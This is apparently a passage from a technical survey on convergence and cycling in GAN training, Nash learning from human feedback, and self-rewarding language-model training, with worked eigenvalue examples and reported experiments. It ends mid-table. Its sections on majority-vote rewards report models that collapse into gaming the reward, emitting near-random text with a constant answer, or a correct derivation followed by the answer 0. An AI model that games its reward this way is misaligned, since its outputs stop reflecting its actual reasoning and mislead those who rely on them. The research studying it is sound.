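Most theorems on GANs assume a resting point at which the generator matches the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, study cases where the generator can't match the data. In their main example, the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1, and a limit on the generator's weights keeps its output from spreading that widely. They prove that neither the original GAN nor two forms of Wasserstein GAN then has a Nash equilibrium. But the Wasserstein versions do have one when the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

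They also trained three standard GANs on two image datasets for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six cases the objective improved rapidly while the images got much worse. Training therefore hadn't reached an equilibrium, though one may still exist. The result also shows that a generator can depend on a moving discriminator to keep producing good images. Similarly, in the example with the threshold $\tau>2$, the resting point is stable when the judge learns fast, but the policy leaves it as soon as the judge stops learning. A policy under a KL penalty resembles the restricted generator, since the penalty may keep it from matching human answers exactly. Freezing the judge late in a run could therefore damage a policy that joint training was keeping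 stable.

Even when a stable resting point exists, training may end up elsewhere. Hsieh and colleagues add a small term to the opposed example:

$$f(x,y)=xy+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right).$$

The extra term pushes the judge away from zero when $y$ is small and back toward it when $y$ is large. The resting point at zero becomes unstable, and nearby runs move to a cycle of radius about 1.15. No point on the cycle is a resting point, yet the cycle attracts every method the paper analyses, including optimistic and extragradient steps. The proof uses learning rates that shrink to zero. This matters because, in the two-number model, the extra term adds growth of about $\varepsilon h/2$ per step and the extragradient step removes about $h^2/2$, so the damping is smaller than the growth once $h$ falls below $\varepsilon$.

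In another of their examples, a good resting point passes the eigenvalue test, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and a stable cycle lies further out. Runs that start outside the inner cycle don't reach the solution, and noise can push out runs that get near it. Averaging the models along the way doesn't help, because the average can settle at a point that isn't a solution. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training. They also prove that if all the eigenvalues at a resting point have negative real parts, all these methods converge to it with high probability, as long as they start close enough and use small, shrinking steps.

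A method can also fail this test and still work in practice. The Wasserstein GAN with its usual gradient penalty doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN, yet Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that developers have used it successfully. A model can be useful while it circles close to a resting point. For a language model, the eigenvalues are most useful for identifying the kind of trouble to expect. Rotation calls for damping or a faster, well-anchored judge, whereas a zero eigenvalue along a direction that changes the model's answers calls for information from outside the loop.

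## Checking whether preferences go round in a circle

In the examples so far, rotation came from a judge that reacts to the policy. A policy that plays against itself under a fixed preference rule can also rotate if the preferences are *intransitive*, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No single score can represent such preferences, because it would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$. If each answer beats the next with the same probability, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pair, however strong the actual preferences are.

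A population can have circular preferences even when none of its members does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equally large groups of people who compare answers A, B and C. One group always prefers A to B, another B to C, and the third C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. When a randomly chosen person compares two answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three.

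Reward maximisation handles this population badly. If the group that prefers A to B shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35% each, a reward model scores B slightly above the rest, and a policy that maximises the score always answers B. If that group is instead slightly larger than the others, the policy always answers A. In the 30% case, the alternative that Munos and colleagues propose would answer A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time, and this mix changes smoothly with the sizes of the groups.

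A circle causes lasting trouble only if it includes the best answers. If one answer beats every other (a Condorcet winner), a policy trained by self-play in small steps moves towards it, and any circle among the other answers has less effect as they become less probable. Cycling should therefore be rare on prompts with a single right answer that the judge can recognise, and more common on matters of taste.

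### The best worst-case win rate

Munos and colleagues call their approach Nash learning from human feedback. It starts with a *preference model* $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, which takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Writing $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the average over prompts and sampled answers, the goal is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

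The policy $\pi'$ is the most damaging rival. The solution is the von Neumann winner described earlier, which wins at least half the time against every rival. Both sides have the same options, so one network can play both. The network generates two answers, the preference model compares them, and the update makes the first answer more likely if its win probability is above one half. Most versions also penalise both players for KL divergence from a reference model $\mu$, with weight $\tau$. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium.

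### Why self-play goes round

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. With a payoff of 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss, and the options in the order rock, paper, scissors, the payoff matrix is

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1\\1&0&-1\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The equilibrium plays each option a third of the time. A standard learning rule, the multiplicative update, raises the probability of options that do well against the current policy:

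$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\propto\pi_t(i)\exp\big(\eta\,(B\pi_t)_i\big).$$

Near the uniform mix, write $\log\pi_t(i)=\log\tfrac13+\delta_t(i)$. Then $\pi_t(i)\approx\tfrac13(1+\delta_t(i))$, and because every row of $B$ adds up to zero, a step of $\eta=0.3$ gives

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I+0.1B)\,\delta_t.$$

The eigenvalues of $B$ in the directions that matter are $\pm i\sqrt3$, so the update has eigenvalues $1\pm0.173i$, whose absolute value is $\sqrt{1.03}\approx1.015$. Each step therefore increases the distance from the uniform mix by about 1.5%. A full turn takes about 37 steps and multiplies the distance by 1.7.

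The growth continues further out. Each column of $B$ adds up to zero, so the payoffs cancel in the product of the three probabilities, and only the normalising factor can change that product. This factor makes the product fall at every step, unless the policy is uniform or gives some option zero probability. The policy therefore moves towards the edge, where it plays almost pure rock, then almost pure paper, then almost pure scissors. In continuous time, the product stays constant and the policy follows a closed orbit.

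Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved a much more general version. When the players in a zero-sum game use regularised learning, a family that includes the continuous form of this update, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result holds for different regularisers, even if the players don't use the same one.

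The average of the policies converges if the learning rule has no regret. *Regret* is the total payoff of the best fixed option in hindsight minus the learner's total payoff, and under a no-regret rule it grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. A policy that plays itself in a symmetric game has an average payoff of exactly zero, so its regret divided by $T$ is the most that any fixed answer could win against the average of all policies so far. As this goes to zero, the average becomes impossible to exploit. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for a class of zero-sum games with many players. For multiplicative updates, the guarantee requires a step size that shrinks as the run gets longer. A fixed step of 0.3 guarantees only an approximate solution.

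This average is hard to use when the product is a single network, because it is a mixture of behaviours. Answering a prompt from it would mean picking a past model at random and using its reply. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) note in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that storing and running every past language model is impractical. Averaging the models' weights gives one network, but its answers generally don't follow the average of the earlier distributions. Weight averaging can still be worth trying. Munos and colleagues trained policies against a moving average of their own weights, then compared the averaged model with the last one. The averaged model won 66% of comparisons with slow averaging, but only 48% with faster averaging.

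### Pulling the policy towards a reference

A KL penalty makes the last policy converge by adding damping. In rock-paper-scissors, the update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\propto\pi_t(i)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(i)^{\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta\,(B\pi_t)_i\big).$$

With $\eta=0.3$, $\tau=0.1$ and a uniform reference, the matrix near the equilibrium is $0.97I+0.1B$. Its eigenvalues are $0.97\pm0.173i$, with absolute value $0.985$, so the distance to the equilibrium now shrinks by about 1.5% a step. At this step size, a $\tau$ of about 0.05 is just enough to stop the growth, and halving the step size roughly halves the $\tau$ needed. Weaker preferences also need a smaller $\tau$. In the example with three equal groups, the preferred answer in each pair wins only two times in three, so the payoffs are a third as large. Without a penalty, the distance then grows by 0.17% a step, and a $\tau$ of about 0.006 stops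 it.

The penalty also moves the equilibrium unless the reference is already there. If the reference is slightly off the uniform mix, the new equilibrium's distance from the uniform mix is a fraction $\tau/\sqrt{\tau^2+1/3}$ of the reference's, which is 17% for $\tau=0.1$ and 87% for $\tau=1$. Whether the shift is a loss depends on the preference model. If the model is more accurate on answers like the reference policy's, an equilibrium closer to the reference may have higher true quality.

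Their algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent as well. The policy plays against $\pi_t^\mu\propto\pi_t^{1-\eta\tau}\mu^{\eta\tau}$, a version of itself slightly closer to the reference, and takes its multiplicative step from there. The theorem bounds the KL divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the current policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau,\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau,\pi_t)+2\eta_t^2.$$

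If the step size shrinks as $\eta_t=2/(\tau(t+2))$, the divergence after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. For $\tau=0.1$, this guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof does not apply to neural networks, because it assumes exact win rates and a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every answer to every prompt.

For language models, Munos and colleagues replaced the exact step with policy gradients. They tested the result on text summarisation, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the final judge. Every trained model beat the starting model at least 94% of the time. The best one, which trained against itself mixed with a little of the starting model, won about 60% of comparisons against a standard RLHF model and 59% against a model trained by pure self-play. A model trained only against the fixed starting model beat that model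 94% of the time but beat the RLHF model just 15% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that they didn't tune the methods and that a comparison with RLHF also depends on the quality of the reward and preference models.

### Returning to the original equilibrium

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removes the shift by resetting the reference. The policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, that equilibrium becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. With penalty weight $\alpha$ and step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the distance to the current penalised equilibrium by at most $1/(1+\eta\alpha)$, provided that the payoffs satisfy convexity and smoothness conditions and $\eta$ is small relative to $\alpha$. The references then converge to the equilibrium of the original game. In rock-paper-scissors with a pull of 0.1, each round,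 if solved exactly, would remove about 83% of the remaining distance to that equilibrium.

The practical version differs from the theory in a way that matters for cycling. It freezes the opponent along with the reference and replaces both at the end of a round. If the policy fully optimises its objective in such a round, the result is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi_{\mathrm{old}})/\alpha\big).$$

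This is a plain multiplicative update with step $1/\alpha$, the kind that spirals outward in rock-paper-scissors. The theorem assumes that both players move, so it doesn't cover this version. The same applies to any loop that trains against a frozen copy of the policy with a KL penalty towards that copy.

This caused no visible problems in the language-model experiments. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for safety over three rounds, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's in 52%, 70% and 80% of cases. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only 30%, with more than half the comparisons tied. Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of general benchmarks rose only from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds. Repeated resets let the policy move further from the original model than a fixed penalty would, so the result depends more on the preference model's accuracy.

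### Looking ahead

The extragradient method from the previous section damps the cycling without moving the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with no penalty and a step size of 0.3, it changes the eigenvalues from $1\pm0.173i$ to $0.97\pm0.173i$, the same values that the pull of 0.1 gave.

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, EGPO, combines it with a KL penalty and replaces the gradient at the trial step with win rates against the trial policy. They prove that the expected divergence of the last policy from the regularised equilibrium shrinks like $(1-\eta\beta)^T$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Noise in the measured win rates adds an error proportional to the noise variance divided by $\beta$. With a uniform reference policy and a small enough penalty, the last policy also gets within any chosen tolerance of the original equilibrium.

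The theorem again assumes a tabular policy, and it requires a step size of at most $1/(\beta+2|\mathcal Y|+1)$, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible answers. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{500}$ answers of 100 tokens, so the allowed step size is practically zero. The method also requires answers sampled uniformly from all possible ones. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current policy at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random.

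With Gemma-2-2B, EGPO beat the reference model about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 70–72% for Magnetic Preference Optimization. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Magnetic Preference Optimization only 51–53% of the time. The preference model that trained the policies also judged these comparisons, so the win rates measure how well each method optimised for that model's preferences and are weak evidence of true quality.

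### Staying close to a recent copy

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove convergence for policies that share weights across answers, as neural networks do. Their analysis of plain self-play requires a sufficiently strong KL penalty, because the best reply to the policy changes as the policy learns. They remove this requirement by adding a second penalty that keeps the policy close to a recent copy of itself. An inner loop solves the game with both penalties, and an outer loop then updates the copy. The last policy converges with high probability, up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent the required updates.

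The guarantee requires that small gradients imply a nearly unexploitable policy, that the policy and its objective vary smoothly with the weights, and that the number of comparisons per step grow during the run. Tiapkin and colleagues verify these conditions for tabular policies and for a class of well-behaved parameterisations that may not include real language models. Their practical algorithm, Nash Prox, also departs from the proof by replacing the occasional copy with a moving average of the weights.

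In games with 100 options and circular preferences, with a small neural network as the policy, Nash Prox got closer to the equilibrium than EGPO, Nash-MD and online IPO (a form of self-play), while online DPO diverged. In the language-model test, Gemma-3-4B was trained with one preference model, and a separate, larger model was the final judge. Nash Prox won 53% of comparisons against online DPO and 56% against online IPO. This test left out Nash-MD and EGPO because existing implementations would have needed an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

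### Playing the average

Cai and colleagues make the average itself the policy that plays. A no-regret algorithm runs in the background and proposes a policy $x_t$, but the player uses the running average $\bar x_t$ of all proposals. If $\bar u_t$ is the list of payoffs that the options earn against the opponent's average, the player can recover what they would have earned against the opponent's latest proposal:

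$$u_t=t\,\bar u_t-\sum_{k<t}u_k.$$

The background algorithm receives $u_t$ and behaves exactly as if it had played its own proposals. This works because payoffs are linear in each side's probabilities, as win rates are. With an optimistic multiplicative update in the background, the last policy's exploitability falls in proportion to $(\log d)/T$, where $d$ is the number of options. The dependence on $d$ is mild even for language models, since $\log d$ grows only in proportion to answer length. But the player still has to use a mixture of all past policies, and averaging weights doesn't produce that mixture in a single network. The main text contains no language-model experiment.

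The following calculations for rock-paper-scissors use a step of 0.3, a uniform reference, and a pull of 0.1 in the methods that have one. In general, the methods marked "regularised" settle at a point other than the original equilibrium.

| Update | Equilibrium it approaches | Factor on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplicative | None | 1.015 per step |
| KL penalty | Regularised | 0.985 per step |
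| Nash-MD | Regularised | 0.984 per step |
| Extragradient, no penalty | Original | 0.985 per step |
| EGPO | Regularised | 0.955 per step |
| Reference resets, each game solved exactly | Original | 0.17 per reset |
| Additional pull of 1 towards a copy, each game solved exactly | Regularised | 0.80 per new copy |

The extragradient methods need two evaluations of the win rates per step. Resetting the reference is also slower than it looks, because closing 90% of the gap to the equilibrium of the weakly penalised game takes about 156 steps, compared with 6 or 7 for the game with the additional pull.

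### How common are circles?

Researchers have long studied whether individual people have circular preferences, and Munos and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work on the question. Zhou and colleagues accept that individuals may be consistent but cite a 1954 study to argue that populations often aren't. Neither argument shows how often preferences between language-model answers are circular, so developers need to measure this for their own judge and prompts.

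One direct way is to collect triples of answers to the same prompt and compare all three pairs. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, so a few circular verdicts prove little. If the judge outputs probabilities, the log-odds are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}+\log\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}+\log\frac{P(C\succ A)}{P(A\succ C)}=0,$$

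whereas in the example with three equal groups the sum is $3\log2\approx2.1$. A nonzero sum shows that no Bradley–Terry score fits, though the preferences may still be transitive. The order in which the judge sees the answers can also produce false circles. In the language-model test by Tiapkin and colleagues, about 40% of the final judge's verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, and they excluded those verdicts from the win rates.

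Circles between whole policies are weaker evidence of circular preferences than circles between answers. Suppose every answer has a true score and the higher score always wins. One policy writes answers with scores 2, 4 and 9 equally often, another does the same with 1, 6 and 8, and a third with 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Yet the answers are fully ordered by score, and a policy that always wrote the answer with score 9 would never lose to any of the three.

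The published comparisons show little sign of circular preferences, even between policies. Munos and colleagues' results include a circle in which the RLHF model beats the self-play model, which beats one of the averaged models, which beats the RLHF model. But each win rate is about 51%, and distinguishing that from 50% with reasonable confidence takes around 10,000 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues describe their preference model as non-transitive because Magnetic Preference Optimization beats Nash-MD directly but has a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference model. That pattern is hard to explain with a single score per policy, but it isn't a circle, and their win rates put all the methods in one consistent order.

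The methods that Tiapkin and colleagues compared also form a consistent order. Online DPO, which had diverged in the games with circular preferences, beat online IPO 53% to 47% in the language-model test. This may be because the preference model used in training was close to transitive on those prompts, though differences in tuning could have the same effect.

The evidence for cycling in these papers therefore comes from proofs and small games. Tiapkin and colleagues observed non-monotonic progress in rock-paper-scissors and in the games with 100 options, and Wang and colleagues found that standard methods converged poorly in a simplified form of poker. None of the four papers with language-model experiments reports a run that cycles. Their experiments weren't well suited to finding one, because they mostly compared selected or final models, or measured progress against a fixed starting model.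 A run could circle among policies that all beat the starting model 95% of the time, and its win rate against that model would stay flat.

### When the preference rule changes too

All the convergence theorems above assume that the preference rule stays fixed, so they don't apply to a loop that retrains its preference model during the run. Cai and colleagues list faster convergence in games that change over time as future work.

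Munos and colleagues argue that retraining is less disruptive for a preference model than for a reward model. The probability that a random person prefers one answer to another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so new comparisons refine an estimate of the same quantity. This holds exactly only with unlimited data and a model that can represent any preference. With finite data, the preference model is most accurate on the kinds of answers it has seen, and retraining can still shift the equilibrium.

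A convergent method can tolerate slow shifts in the equilibrium. If each step multiplies the policy's distance to the equilibrium by $\rho$, and the equilibrium moves by at most $\Delta$ per step, the policy eventually stays within $\rho\Delta/(1-\rho)$ of the equilibrium. For $\rho=0.985$, that is about $66\Delta$. This bound applies when the shifts come from outside the loop. If the policy's own answers determine how the preference model changes, the eigenvalue test has to cover both learners together.

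With reward models, retraining can itself cause a cycle, even when people's preferences never change. Suppose the policy in the example with three equal groups nearly always answers B. New comparisons then mostly pair B with A or C, and since A usually beats B while C usually loses to it, the new reward model scores A highest. The policy moves to A, the next reward model favours C, and the one after that favours B again, even though every label is an honest human judgment. Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds weakens the effect, because each new score then depends on how an answer does against the policy's past answers as well as its current ones.

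## Rewards taken from the model's own confidence or majority vote

The simplest loop of type (a) has the reward $r_t(y)=\log\pi_t(y)$ (leaving out the prompt). Suppose a round maximises this reward minus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_t)/\beta$. Multiplying the objective by $\beta$ doesn't move its maximum and gives

$$(1+\beta)\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_t(y)-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_t^{1+\beta}/Z\big),$$

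where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_t^{1+\beta}$ over all answers. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t^{1+\beta}/Z$. Each round raises every probability to the power $1+\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because $\beta$ divides the KL term here, a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The exponent $1+1/\beta$ given earlier is the same result for a penalty that $\beta$ multiplies.

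After $t$ rounds the exponent is $(1+\beta)^t$. For example, suppose $\beta=0.5$ and the model starts with probability 0.5 on a wrong answer, 0.4 on the right answer and 0.1 on a third answer to the same prompt.

| Rounds | Wrong answer | Right answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.396 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.613 | 0.371 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.319 | 0.003 |
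| 5 | 0.845 | 0.155 | under 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |

The right answer loses little probability at first, because most of the leading answer's gain comes from the third. Over a set of prompts, the same process can raise accuracy. If 30% of prompts look like this one and the other 70% have the right answer at 0.5 and the wrong one at 0.4, average accuracy rises from 47% to 64% in five rounds and levels off at 70%, the share of prompts on which the initial model's most likely answer was right. A rise in accuracy without any outside labels is therefore not evidence that the loop has produced new correct answers.

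Log-probability also scores whole texts, so different wordings of the same solution are scored separately. Suppose the right answer has 1,000 wordings with probability 0.0005 each, and a short wrong reply has a single wording with probability 0.01. The right answer starts out 50 times as probable as the wrong one. After three rounds, the short reply is about 25 times as probable as all 1,000 wordings together. Majority voting avoids this by counting final answers.

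### What the convergence theorem covers

Fu and colleagues analyse rounds that learn from $n$ sampled pairs of answers instead of reaching the exact optimum. They summarise how concentrated the policy is by its *condition number*,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the policy's own most probable answer to $x$. The prompt in the table starts with a value of 2. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over $M$ answers has $\kappa=M$. Long answers make the number large very quickly: if the favourite token has probability 0.9 at each of 100 positions, $\kappa$ is about 38,000.

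A policy with a large $\kappa$ rarely samples its favourite answer, so one round has little data from which to identify it. Fu and colleagues prove that for some problems, whatever the algorithm, a single round fails on a share of prompts of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the algorithm can choose from. Repeated rounds do better, because the condition number contracts:

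$$\kappa_T\le U+q^T(\kappa_0-U),\qquad q\approx\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

$U$ is the limiting value, and $c$ is the smallest probability that any model in the run gives to its most likely answer on any prompt. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each round would divide the initial excess by about 11, ignoring constants. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

They count a round as a failure on a prompt if the new policy gives its own most probable answer a probability of at most 1/2, whether or not that answer is correct, so the claim is narrower than it sounds. Above 1/2, picking the most likely token at every step is certain to produce that answer. In the table, the starting policy counts as a failure, and one round later it counts as a success because the probability of the wrong answer has reached 0.554.

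The claim about the starting model is also weaker than the exponential rate suggests. The bound on failures after $T$ rounds is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt c}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}.$$

Only the second term shrinks with more rounds. But $c$ covers the initial model too, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can improve the bound by at most a factor of two. The theorem also assumes a very weak KL penalty. With 10,000 pairs, one exact round would raise probabilities to roughly the 100th power, which would almost complete the sharpening.

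### Majority votes in real training runs

With majority voting, the most common answer earns 1 and all others earn 0, so an exact round with the same penalty multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{\beta}$. The wrong answer in the example would reach a probability of 0.92 after five rounds. A vote over a finite number of samples is noisier. With 32 samples, the right answer would still win the first vote about a quarter of the time. If every prompt evolved separately, accuracy would approach that of the initial majority vote and stay there, but real runs have done both better and worse.

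Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a method they call Self-Rewarded Training. Each step takes 16 problems, samples 32 solutions to each, and rewards the solutions whose final answer matches the most common one. They used three training sets and measured accuracy on separate contest problems. With two of the sets, accuracy roughly doubled, about the same gain as from training on the true answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of the final accuracy that true answers gave, then fell steeply, while training on true answers continued to improve accuracy.

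The fall coincided with a sudden jump in both the vote reward and the KL divergence from the initial model. Afterwards, the model wrote nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for the reward, because identical answers always win the vote. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, so a gain of 0.1 in average reward could offset an increase of 100 in the divergence. Once all samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, and a method that compares them with each other gets no learning signal. Only the weak KL penalty then pulls the model back towards its initial state. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping at the peak, which can be located with a small labelled validation set.

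Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a model giving a constant answer while its reasoning was still sound. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards, and it improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward. The vote depends only on final answers, so the model isn't rewarded for keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning.

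In these experiments, majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pre-training. When Rahman and colleagues instead rewarded *self-certainty*, a confidence measure based on how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform, training collapsed in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable under voting on mathematics, collapsed after about 200 steps.

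In another experiment, they replaced some of the true answers with the initial model's most frequent wrong answer, the same kind of error a majority vote makes, and kept these labels fixed throughout the run. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced. But the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models collapsed on science when the labels came from their own current votes, which changed as the models trained. This suggests that wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse, though the comparison isn't exact because the vote runs used half as many problems.

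The starting model matters too. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained nothing from majority-vote rewards. Its base version improved modestly when Rahman and colleagues first trained it on written-out reasoning, and much more when they trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before that. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect.

### Votes from a paraphrase or a slower copy

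One remedy is to make the vote less dependent on the answers it scores. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) test two ways of doing this in *Co-rewarding*. In the first, the model answers both a problem and a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. In the second, a teacher model provides the votes. Its weights are a moving average of the policy's weights, and they follow the policy quickly at first and more slowly later. A third version combines the two methods. The researchers report stable training and an average improvement of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods on mathematical benchmarks, with an improvement of 7.49% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The scores for Qwen3-8B-Base are more mixed.

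| Source of the reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.82 | 20.93 | 3.75 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.26 | 54.22 | 17.15 |
| Plain majority vote | 79.8 | 89.76 | 49.09 | 15.83 |
| Votes crossed between paraphrases | 81.2 | 93.70 | 51.20 | 15.10 |
| Votes from a slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.42 | 53.46 | 14.48 |
| Both | 81.4 | 90.98 | 54.07 | 13.33 |

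All three versions beat plain voting on the first three benchmarks and fall below it on AIME24, the hardest one. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to less than one problem. The GSM8K results are also weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. GSM8K questions are school arithmetic, and the model already solves 72% of the harder MATH500 problems, so it probably scored 28% on GSM8K because of how it wrote its answers.

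Neither change removes the bad resting point, but both make it harder to reach. A policy that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to every paraphrase, and its moving average soon does the same, so it still earns the full reward. But a shortcut must now work across different wordings, or last long enough to pass into the teacher. In the two-number model of an agreeing pair, a slower judge gives the starting point more influence but adds no pull towards the truth. The second version also uses the moving average as the reference for its KL penalty, so the penalty no longer ties the policy to the initial model.

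### When wrong votes cancel

The sharpening argument treats each prompt as if it had its own adjustable probabilities, but in a neural network all prompts share one set of weights. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that this sharing is why voting works as well as it does. Each update is the sum of the gradients from all the prompts in a batch. On the three models tested, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output at batch sizes of 64 or more. A wrong vote therefore hardly affects the answer to its own prompt, and it does damage only if the errors on many prompts push the weights in a common direction.

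To measure this, Wilson and colleagues compute two updates from the same samples: $G_{\mathrm{gold}}$, which uses the true answers, and $G_{\mathrm{vote}}$, which uses the votes. They then split the second into a part along the first and a part $E_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$G_{\mathrm{vote}}=(1-u)\,G_{\mathrm{gold}}+E_\perp.$$

The number $u$ is the share of the useful step that the votes fail to deliver, and losing it is like using a lower learning rate. Only $E_\perp$ turns the update, and its relative length $R=\lVert E_\perp\rVert/\lVert G_{\mathrm{gold}}\rVert$ is the *misdirection*. For a batch of $B$ prompts with a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong votes,

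$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of a single prompt's error and gold gradient, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the gold gradients, respectively, align across prompts. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows like the square root of their number, but if they share a direction, it grows in proportion to their number. If $\rho_e=0$, misdirection shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong. Otherwise it levels off at $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. With 40% of votes wrong, $s_e=s_g$ and $\rho_g=0.02$, the formula gives the following values of $R$.

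| Prompts in the batch | Errors share no direction ($\rho_e=0$) | Errors share a direction ($\rho_e=0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's gold gradients had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.022 on prompts where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 on the others. The average for the vote errors was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards.

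Any comparison of the vote and gold updates has to allow for sampling noise, because most of each gradient is specific to its prompt. Even two gold updates from separate halves of the prompts have a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues correct for this by dividing the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other by $\sqrt{YZ}$, where $Y$ is the cosine between the two gold halves and $Z$ the cosine between the two vote halves. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives $0.834/\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}\approx1.00$. Across all five models, from the Qwen and Llama families, the corrected cosine lies between 0.99 and 1.02, and every 95% interval includes 1. The intervals for the Llama models are wide, however, and extend as low as 0.92, which corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees.

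These comparisons leave out prompts on which the 16 samples were all right or all wrong, because rewards based on the true answers give no gradient there. A majority vote can still reinforce a mistake on the all-wrong prompts. When Wilson and colleagues put the omitted prompts back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine barely changed, at 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Real batches include such prompts, so updates from votes are noisier than the main results suggest.

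Their test with artificial errors shows most clearly that the pattern of mistakes matters more than their number. They flipped a share of the gold rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The corrected cosines with the gold update were:

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the length rule |
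|---|---|---|
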